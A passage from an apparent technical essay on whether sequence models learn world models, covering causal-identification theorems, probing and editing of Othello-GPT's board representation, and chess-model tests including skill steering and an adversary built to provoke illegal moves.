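Now suppose the hospital lets the model make the decisions by sampling from its predictions. The model treats a random 45 percent of patients. When it continues the record, it takes its own decision to treat as the clinician's. Eight in nine of the patients the clinician treats show the sign (0.40 / 0.45), so the model assigns an 89 percent probability that a patient it treated has the sign, when the true figure is still 50 percent.

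This error makes later predictions wrong. Suppose half of patients have the sign, and 90 percent of them improve after treatment, compared with 30 percent of those without it. In the clinician's records, 83 percent of treated patients improve, because she mostly treats people who have the sign. If the model chooses patients at random, only 60 percent will improve, but it will still predict 83 percent.

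Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 83 percent is an observational probability, P(improve | treat), which is how often treated patients improve when the clinician decides as usual. The 60 percent is an interventional probability, P(improve | do(treat)), which is how often patients improve when someone imposes the treatment regardless of her reasons.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, gives each box a probability of one half. Given the expert's choice, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random but still predicts a prize with certainty.

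Ortega and colleagues trace the error to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o its result. If an expert who knew θ chose the action, then

P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is what the expert's choice reveals about the hidden fact. If the model chose the action without knowing the fact, its choice reveals nothing and the factor has to go:

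P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

A model that follows the second formula learns only from the results of its actions. Its first choices are guesses, but under broad conditions its behaviour approaches the expert's. Choosing between the formulas requires knowing that the prize was in place before anyone chose a box. If opening a box put the prize there, the choice would determine its location. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a system to treat its own actions differently from outside events, but this requires separate error signals for the two.

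Self-delusion is less of a danger when the model can see everything the expert saw, because the two formulas then give the same predictions. In chess, the moves so far determine the position, so a model's own moves can't lead it to infer that a piece stands somewhere else. It can still be wrong about who is playing. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes "predictor-policy incoherence", in which the hidden variable is the model's implicit guess about what kind of player is producing its moves. For example, suppose a model trained on players of all strengths looks for moves that usually lead to a win. It might avoid a sacrifice that needs a precise follow-up because most players who tried it missed the follow-up, even if the model would have found it.

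### What a better-informed observer still can't predict

The clinician's records are missing an important fact, which may seem enough to explain why a model can't work out her reasons. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines whether an observer with much more information can predict what an AI agent will do once its environment changes. The observer can watch the agent make every possible decision many times and see all the results. The observer also knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment.

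Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll call A and B here only for convenience of comparison. 

Blood pressure also affects how well treatments A and B work. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions about everything the observer could see. In both, A works for 40 percent of patients and B for 60 percent. The models differ once patients start taking another drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. In the first model, A then works for 20 percent and B for 80 percent. In the second, A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. The AI will now choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second, but its past behaviour is the same either way.

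The two models can differ because only 40 percent of patients already had that blood pressure, and nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 percent when a drug changes theirs. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In its simplest form, an observer can be sure the AI won't choose A only if B's advantage among patients who already had the new blood pressure is larger than the share of patients who did not, with both measured as fractions of all patients. B works for all of the 40 percent and A for half of them, so B's advantage is 20 percent, which is less than the 60 percent it would have to exceed. If 90 percent of patients had already had that blood pressure, the same advantage would have been enough, because it would only have had to exceed 10 percent.

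A model that predicts a human expert usually has less information than this observer. Experts don't try every treatment on every kind of patient, and their beliefs about what works may be wrong. So accurate prediction may narrow down what an expert believes about cause and effect, but it generally won't determine it.

### Competence under changed conditions

Other theorems do force an agent to have learned about causes, but they start from a much stronger premise than accurate prediction. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of variables that influence one another, some of them hidden. The value of the decision depends on those variables. They assume that:

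- the decision doesn't change the variables that determine its value, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis;
- no single decision is best in every possible environment;
- the agent decides almost optimally after a very large set of interventions, which can alter any variable, and after any random mixture of them;
- the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

The last assumption makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that had to discover the change itself would need at least as much knowledge.

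Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions are enough to identify which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the value of the decision. The only exceptions are environments whose probabilities are so finely tuned that they would never arise by chance. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstructed model has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

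The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose a drug causes a disorder in an unknown fraction p of patients. Treating someone who has the disorder is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. A doctor learns that each patient has received the drug with probability q and is otherwise certain to be free of the disorder. The expected value of treating a patient is

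q × (p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

so the best policy is to treat once q exceeds 1/(2p). If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. (If p is below one half, the same method works with a comparison group that is certain to have the disorder.) Repeating the procedure with patients who have been kept off the drug gives the fraction who would have had the disorder anyway, and a difference between the two fractions is the drug's effect. The full proof does this for one variable after another, working backwards from those that directly affect the value of the decision.

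The theorem also covers predictors, because a prediction is a decision whose value is its accuracy. Suppose a model correctly predicted how often the clinician treats patients, whatever share of them showed the sign. It would forecast 80 percent if everyone showed it and 10 percent if nobody did, and these are the two rates that her original records leave open. The model would be forced to represent her goals as well only if it also had to predict accurately after those goals changed. What a predictor must learn about an expert therefore depends on which changes its predictions must stay accurate under.

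Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. The agent has "learned" a causal model only in this sense. An impossibly large lookup table would also meet this standard, as it would for exact prediction, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has a world model inside it.

### Competence at many goals

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 proves far less than its famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby counted that fixed response as a model. But the response could be the same in every state. For a room that is always too cold, the best regulator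 may be a heater that is always on, which represents nothing about the room.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that are competent at many goals instead of agents that control one quantity. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

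The agent's choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals nearly as well as the bound requires.

The proof again uses the point at which an agent's choice switches. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. Before pulling it 100 times, a robot must commit to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The best choice is "more than r" when r is below 30 and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher. Anyone who sees where the robot switches can therefore estimate the probability.

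Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

No such theorem is possible if every goal concerns only the next state. To choose the lever most likely to open a door, a robot needs to know which lever is best, but not how often any of them works. Next-step predictors may still need a model of the future, because they have to give probabilities rather than pick a best action. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied stored information about later steps even when it made no difference to the next one.

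An agent also needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals in one environment than to do so across changed environments. If a fever and a rash always appear together, an agent may be able to plan perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone intervenes on one of them directly. Similarly, an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by seeing it act in several environments, even if its behaviour is optimal, as with the taxi driver and the new toll.

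*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents that do well on average rather than on every task, sometimes act at random, and see only part of their environment. The paper turns prediction into bets. Suppose an event will happen with probability 0.9 after a given series of actions, and the agent bets for or against it. Betting for it wins 90 percent of the time. An agent that bets against it with probability w wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8w, so if the agent falls no more than 5 percent short of the best possible result, w can be at most about 0.06.

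This limits what the agent can forget. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory treats them alike must get at least one of the bets wrong. An agent with low average losses on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the histories. The result resembles the earlier proof that an optimal predictor must distinguish histories in different predictive states, but it also applies to agents that make some mistakes.

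Even perfect betting may leave the probabilities undetermined, since an agent would make the same bet whether an event had a 60 or a 90 percent chance. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different chances of winning. But these probabilities don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient without a treatment. If 60 percent of patients recover with the treatment and 40 percent without it, the share who recover only because of it could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

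In all of Nayebi's results, an agent has to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test. His tasks specify the actions in advance and require the agent to predict what will follow. An expert's records show only what followed the actions the expert chose for their own reasons.

### When imitation could meet the premise

Accurate imitation of one clinician at one clinic satisfies none of these theorems. But large language models train on far more varied records, and variety can make causes identifiable. Suppose the training data include the clinician's work at both clinics, along with the share of patients who showed the sign at each. If she treats patients with the sign at rate a and the rest at rate b, then

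0.5a + 0.5b = 0.45

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.17.

The only solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. The model has no data on whether any individual patient has the sign, but the data from the two clinics together determine how the sign affects her decisions, if she decides the same way at both.

Text also contains reports of experiments. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so whether patients receive it doesn't depend on whether they have the sign. If half the patients in such a trial have the sign, 60 percent of those treated will improve, and a model that learns to predict the trial's results has learned the interventional figure without intervening itself. Passive training can therefore give a model more than observational knowledge, but only if the records contain the necessary information. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify.

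A model can fit the data without learning the causes, even when the data identify them. It could memorise that the clinician treats 45 percent of patients at one clinic and 17 percent at the other. Its loss on new patients from those clinics would be as low as that of a model that had worked out how often the clinician treats patients with and without the sign. At a third clinic, where 30 percent of patients show the sign, the second model would predict that 31 percent are treated, while the first might still predict 17 or 45 percent.

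## Reading and editing the board inside models trained on Othello moves

Theorems about behaviour don't show which solution training will find, so researchers have trained small transformers on Othello moves and searched the models' activations for a representation of the board.

### From moves to a board

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game begins with two discs of each colour in the centre, and the players take turns adding one. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and when neither can move, the player with more discs wins.

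The record of a game lists only the squares where players put their discs. Suppose letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, with Black starting on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play only at C4, C6 or E6. The record so far contains only the token C5, which doesn't show that the disc on D5 changed colour. That disc may change colour many more times before the game ends.

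In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such records. A program picked each move at random from the legal ones, so no player was trying to win these games. The model received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other.

Tracking the board is especially useful for predicting moves when play is random. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the empty squares has a loss of log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, while one that spreads it evenly over the legal moves has a loss of log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. No predictor can do better, because the choice among the ten is random. The gap of 1.6 bits per move is more than six times the largest gap in the earlier example with 0s and 1s, so training strongly favors anything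 that helps identify legal moves.

On new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training and 5 percent for a version trained on championship games. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another on 20 million games that never opened at C5, withholding a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent. This rules out memorising whole games, but is a weaker test of whether the model learned general rules. Different openings can lead to the same board, and a short line of discs looks the same whichever opening produced it, so a model could pass by learning many small patterns.

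The model's error rate also depends on how its moves are chosen. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT play 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable move. It made at least one illegal move in 11.5 percent of these games, which is roughly one illegal move in 500.

### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, a list of 512 numbers after each layer. A linear probe computes a score for each answer as a weighted sum of these numbers, with fixed weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one extra layer, so it can also detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum would miss. The table shows the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong,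 from the best layer to the worst.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Probes of the untrained network do much better than always answering "empty", which would be wrong on 47 percent of squares. This is because even a network with random weights passes on some information about which moves it received, and every square named in the record is occupied. Someone who knew exactly which squares were occupied and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on half of that 47 percent, or 23.5 percent, and the untrained network does slightly worse than this. An error rate has to be well below 23.5 percent to show that a probe has found the colours, which are harder to recover than which squares are occupied.

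By this standard the linear probes recovered almost nothing, while the nonlinear probe after the seventh layer recovered nearly the whole board. The same kind of nonlinear probe, trained the same way, failed on the untrained network. This is evidence that the probe was not computing the colours by itself, and that training the network had put them into a form a small classifier could decode.

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Similarly, a chess player's heart rate might reveal that they are losing without affecting their next move. Testing whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board requires changing that representation and checking whether the model's predictions change.

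### Editing the board

In the game that opened at C5, suppose we could make the model treat the disc on D5 as white again. White's legal moves would then be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves, it should drop C6 and add B5, D3 and F5. The model can't have copied this answer from its training data, because Black can't play C5 without flipping D5, so no legal game reaches this board.

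Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on unreachable boards. In each activation intervention, they adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one chosen square changed, then let the model finish computing its prediction. They had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers also use information that the edit didn't change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour.

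To score an edit, they compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves on the model's list and the legal ones missing from it. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages dropped to 0.12 and 0.06. Since the two lists are equally long, every illegal move on the model's list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the model got every move right after at least 94 percent of edits.

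The edits are much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because they shifted the model's predictions to moves that are legal on the edited board. If the edits had merely disrupted the model, its predictions would have become worse without fitting the new board. The result shows that the representation affects the predictions, but not that every prediction depends on it.

### "Mine" and "yours"

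Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model Li and colleagues studied represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained to read these labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues had concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear, but they had trained their probes on different labels.

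The earlier linear probes failed because a "mine" disc is black when Black is about to move and white when White is. In a linear probe, each number in the activations counts towards the same colour at every turn. Evidence for "mine" favours black on half of the turns and white on the other half, so it cancels out. A nonlinear probe can work out the colour by combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is.

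Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" is also more useful to a predictor, because the rule about trapping discs is then the same for both players and the model doesn't need separate rules for Black and White. The researchers had chosen Black and White, the labels that seemed natural to people watching the game. When a probe fails to find a fact, the model may still represent it in terms that nobody has thought to look for.

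A linear representation also makes editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers, d, to the activations x after each layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where α sets the strength of the edit. This worked as well as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, and they found another direction for discs that the latest move had turned over. When they subtracted it, the model's predictions moved toward what would be legal if the disc had never turned.

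| Edit | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a turned disc by subtraction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

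The last edit was much less successful than the others, possibly because the model also gets the disc's current owner from other information, which the subtraction doesn't remove.

### More models and more data

All of these results come from one small model, and probes have other weaknesses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, point out that a probe can pick up a spurious correlation and that 64 classifiers, one for each square, reveal little about how a model represents the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. On the full set of nearly 24 million random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time.

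The models needed a huge amount of data to reach this accuracy. When GPT-2 was trained from scratch, its top prediction was an illegal move 49 percent of the time after 2,000 games, 27 percent after 20,000, 14 percent after 200,000 and 10 percent after two million. A person can learn the rule for trapping discs in a few minutes. A model that had found that general rule early would have had little left to learn from the next twenty million games, so the slow improvement suggests that these models learned Othello piece by piece. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made them worse at Othello.

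Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game in the same way. They looked for a mapping to align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of 73 to 97 percent on random games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the probes, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim about learning from form alone. But the comparison never involves the actual board, so two models that relied on the same shortcuts would also align. The models they compared had not reliably learned the rules. Each had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27 to 38 percent of their top predictions on random games were illegal.

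### Several sets of rules in one model

If a model is trained on only one game, researchers can't separate its representation of the board from its knowledge of how the board changes. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) addressed this in *MetaOthello* by inventing variants of Othello and training transformers on pairs of them. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a player who traps a line of discs flips only the two at its ends. The same moves can then produce a different board than in standard Othello, and the move record doesn't identify which game is being played.

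The mixed models represented the board in largely the same way for both games. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary Othello and used them to edit the models' internal board during games of the variant. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using probes trained on the variant. The representations diverged mainly on squares where the two games were likely to differ.

Another variant kept Othello's rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The board representations for the two versions looked unrelated until one was rotated, which made them almost identical (a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way). When the researchers fed the model ordinary games and rotated its activations partway through, it predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly. Apart from this rotation, the model's representation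 of the board therefore doesn't depend on which token stands for which square.

When a record fits both Othello and NoMidFlip, a model predicting the next move should weight each game's legal moves by how probable that game is, given the moves so far. From the fifth layer on, a probe could read this probability with about 90 percent accuracy. The researchers traced it to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond to squares where the two games imply different discs. They then steered the model on records that fit both games equally well. Without steering, moves legal only in Othello received 48 percent of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering toward Othello raised this share to 68 percent, and steering toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1 percent. Steering a different component in the fifth layer had no effect.

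This is good evidence that a model can represent which rules apply separately from where the discs are. But the training data contained both sets of rules in equal amounts, so the model only had to choose between rules it had already learned.

In a third variant, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, and they may move next to any disc of their own. Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 of the 20 million training games to be legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello after ten moves, so the training data included almost no longer games of this kind. When they gave the model longer records that were legal in both games, it kept an accurate board for ordinary Othello, but the probe for the variant's board was right on only 67 percent of squares.

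### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules more directly. They replaced one move in each random game with an illegal one and trained linear probes to detect the change from Othello-GPT's activations. The illegal move used an occupied square, trapped nothing, or was legal only for the other player. One probe distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another, which also identified the broken rule, was 78 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

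Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to classify, which is odd because occupancy is the easiest fact about the board to read. Training may have done little to make the model flag such moves, since its training games contained no illegal moves and, once a move is in the record, the model's task is to predict the next one. Legality is relevant before a move, when the model has to spread probability over the legal squares.

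The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, because illegal moves tend to produce smaller shifts. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector picked out the illegal one about 68 percent of the time. A version that first broke the activations into simpler components did so about 75 percent of the time.

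These results are correlational, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Activations differ after legal and illegal moves, but the model may not use the difference. The edits to the model's internal board are better evidence that it has learned the rule about trapping discs, because its predictions followed that rule on boards it had not encountered in training.

### A bag of heuristics

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the model works out the state of the board. They found many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board, rather than a general procedure for turning discs over. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", meaning that the discs belong to the opponent of the player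 about to move.

This rule is often right, but it doesn't account for who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so the neuron can fire when the move at A4 didn't trap them. Later layers correct the mistake. The neuron also doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, although a line of four discs works the same way everywhere. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

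The model seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. For three quarters of these patterns, they found a neuron in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. The neuron usually also detected a few other patterns that allow the same move. Their best guess was that the model is a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

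Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing the neurons made its predictions much worse.

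In a more targeted test, Singh and colleagues removed, for each square, the neurons that were supposed to detect one pattern that makes a move there legal. When that pattern was on the board, the probability of the move fell to less than 1 percent of its original value in only 5.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but the model nearly always had some other way to find the move, which the trees leave out. More than half of the neurons in that layer also could not be described well by a short rule. Singh and colleagues cite separate work by Maar that found mechanisms for tracking ownership across the whole board.

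The model has other ways to find legal moves besides using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where all 64 squares were right with the first layer where all the legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board. This became more common toward the end, when most empty squares are legal anyway. Editing the internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits. The model apparently uses both the board and shortcuts where they are good enough.

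### Do local rules count against a world model?

In Othello-GPT, a bag of heuristics produces a world model, though people often treat the two as opposites. The model's activations contain nearly the whole board, and editing that board changes the predicted moves to match. The definition of a world model doesn't require any particular way of computing the representation, so many crude rules that together get the board right are enough.

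Othello-GPT may also have to rely on local rules because it has only eight layers, too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time. It can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and an early layer can't read from a later one. Comments on the heuristics post make this argument and compare the model with a circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps. Each part of such a circuit performs a trivial check, and it would be hard to tell from one part that the whole circuit does addition. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's local rules, they might similarly amount to an algorithm whose steps run in parallel instead of in sequence.

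The neuron for A4 counts against this suggestion, because it has no equivalent elsewhere. Someone who understands Othello applies one rule about trapping discs along any line on the board. If the model has learned the rule separately for each line, it has learned many consequences of the rule without the rule itself. That would explain why it needed millions of games and why it still makes mistakes a short program would never make.

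The successful edits on unreachable boards don't show whether the model learned a general rule or only local ones. Each board differs from a reachable one by a single disc, and its lines of discs mostly look like lines from ordinary games, so local rules would handle it easily. The test with the missing opening has the same weakness. A better experiment would remove every training game in which a player traps discs along one particular diagonal, and then test the model on that diagonal. Failure there and nowhere else would suggest that the model learned only local rules, since a general rule should still work on that diagonal.

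Of the four underlying causes, the evidence of a world model is strong for the situation but less clear for the rules by which situations change. Othello-GPT behaves correctly in almost every case likely to arise, though it may have nothing that corresponds to the rule as a person would state it. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by using "world model" only for a representation from which one can reconstruct the current state.

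### What random games can't show

These results don't tell us whether a model learns an expert's reasoning or goals, because no expert produced the games. A program chose legal moves at random, so there was no plan for a model to discover. Once a model knows which moves are legal, it can do no better than give them equal probabilities. The games also don't show why good moves work, since good and bad legal moves are equally likely.

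Li and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. They edited each square in turn and mapped which ones affected the model's top prediction. For the model trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal, while a map for the model trained on championship games also highlighted many others.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports features in an Othello model that track "tile stability", which it connects with board control and long-term planning. Strong players value stable discs, which no later move can turn over, but stability follows from the rules alone. A disc in a corner, for example, is always stable because no line can trap it from both sides. Tracking stability would help even a model trained on random games, since it wouldn't have to update discs that can't change owner. The feature would be evidence of planning only if it made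 the model assign higher probability to moves that create stable discs, and in random games that would increase the model's loss.

In the earlier example with ten legal moves, the 3.3 bits that remain after a model has learned the rules are noise. If a strong player were choosing the moves, some of those bits would be predictable. Predicting them would depend on what makes one legal move better than another, or on what the player believes makes it better, and a probe for the discs on each square would detect neither.

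## Testing chess models with unusual positions and games

People who play chess online are trying to win, and the quality of their moves depends on their skill. A model can therefore predict their moves better if it tracks the players' skill as well as the positions of the pieces. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a model learns to track both from next-step prediction.

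### A model trained on human games

Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. The larger model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and usually beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its weakest setting. Memorisation can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

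Linear probes recover the contents of each square from the larger model's activations with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for an untrained network. Each square has 13 possible contents, but at least half of the squares are always empty, so high accuracy is easier to reach than the number of options suggests. Even so, an error rate of 0.4 percent is about one wrong square in every four boards, so the probes must have got every square right on at least 74 percent of boards.

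Facts that matter to strategy were harder to find. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested linear probes for 15 of them in Karvonen's chess model, and six scored below 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the 15, such as whether a queen is on the board, follow directly from the list of moves. Others, such as whether there is a fork (one piece attacking two others at once), depend on the whole position. The model may represent the harder ones in a form that linear probes can't read, or not at all.

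To test whether the model uses its internal board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and deleted that piece from its activations, without changing the list of moves it was given. He sampled five moves from the model in each of 5,000 positions. On a board without the piece, 92.0 percent of the edited model's moves were legal, compared with 40.5 percent for the unedited model, which often moved the missing piece.

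The edit appears to have made the model treat the square as empty, rather than only discouraging it from moving that piece. The 92 percent doesn't show this by itself, because most other moves would have been legal either way. But only 85.4 percent of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved to its square. Discouraging the model from moving one piece wouldn't produce such moves. The edit also had the side effect of making the positions of other pawns less distinct.

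### Estimating the players' skill

Karvonen also trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe of an untrained network. Predicting the exact rating was much harder. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network, and most ratings in the dataset fell between 1550 and 1900.

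He then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding this difference to the model's activations should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting the difference should make it predict weaker ones. The table shows the larger model's percentage score against Stockfish's weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

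| Start of the game | No edit | Toward higher skill | Toward lower skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The second row suggests that the model played badly after random moves partly because it was predicting bad players. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 percent of the games that began with random moves as the work of weak players. The model could play much better, but it was trained to predict what weak players would do next in games like these.

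A player's skill helps cause their moves, and the edits show that the model's estimate of skill affects its predictions. But skill is a shallow cause, like the sentiment that OpenAI's network tracked in Amazon reviews. A model could estimate skill from a rough count of blunders, without representing any of the player's thinking.

A model that plays badly in a strange position may therefore be accurately predicting a weak player. But an illegal move is always a wrong prediction, because even the weakest players' game records contain only legal moves.

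### Playing to provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if the move it chooses is always legal. In symbols, W(s) is the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and m(s) is the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s after which some move is legal.

A model that never castled could still be sound, but a single illegal choice after any legal sequence would show that it isn't.

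Ordinary games are an inefficient way to look for such errors, so Balogh and Jelasity built an adversary that plays White and tries to provoke them. For each of its own legal moves a, it calculates the highest probability that the model would give to any illegal reply b. It then plays the move for which this probability is highest:

a* = the legal move a that maximises [ the largest M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b ].

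The adversary always obeys the rules but doesn't try to win. It might give away its queen if that made an illegal reply more likely.

The researchers trained 24 models, using four training methods on each of six collections of games. One was the usual next-token prediction, and another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two each added a board probe to one of the first two methods and trained it together with the model. The adversary then played 1,000 games against each model, starting from openings in that model's training data.

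None of the 24 models was sound, although those trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on games they hadn't seen. Among the models trained only on next-token prediction, the one trained on 16 million Lichess games resisted the adversary best. At its ordinary rate of 99.85 percent legal moves, it would make an illegal move in about 5 percent of games of average length. The adversary got it to make one in about 39 percent of games, and a variant that added up the probabilities of all illegal replies did so in 48 percent. The adversary succeeded more often against models trained on random games, and against the Lichess model when games began with random openings.

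Balogh and Jelasity also counted a win for the adversary when the model wrongly predicted that the game was over, which can be weaker evidence than an illegal move. Against one model trained on ten million random games, the adversary provoked an illegal move in 44.5 percent of games and a false ending in 50.2 percent. A false ending is a clear mistake for that model, because all its training games ended according to the rules. But 70 percent of the Lichess games ended early, usually because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw. A model trained on those games that predicts an ending after a terrible move may have learned when people resign. In most of their tests, though, the great majority of wins came from illegal moves.

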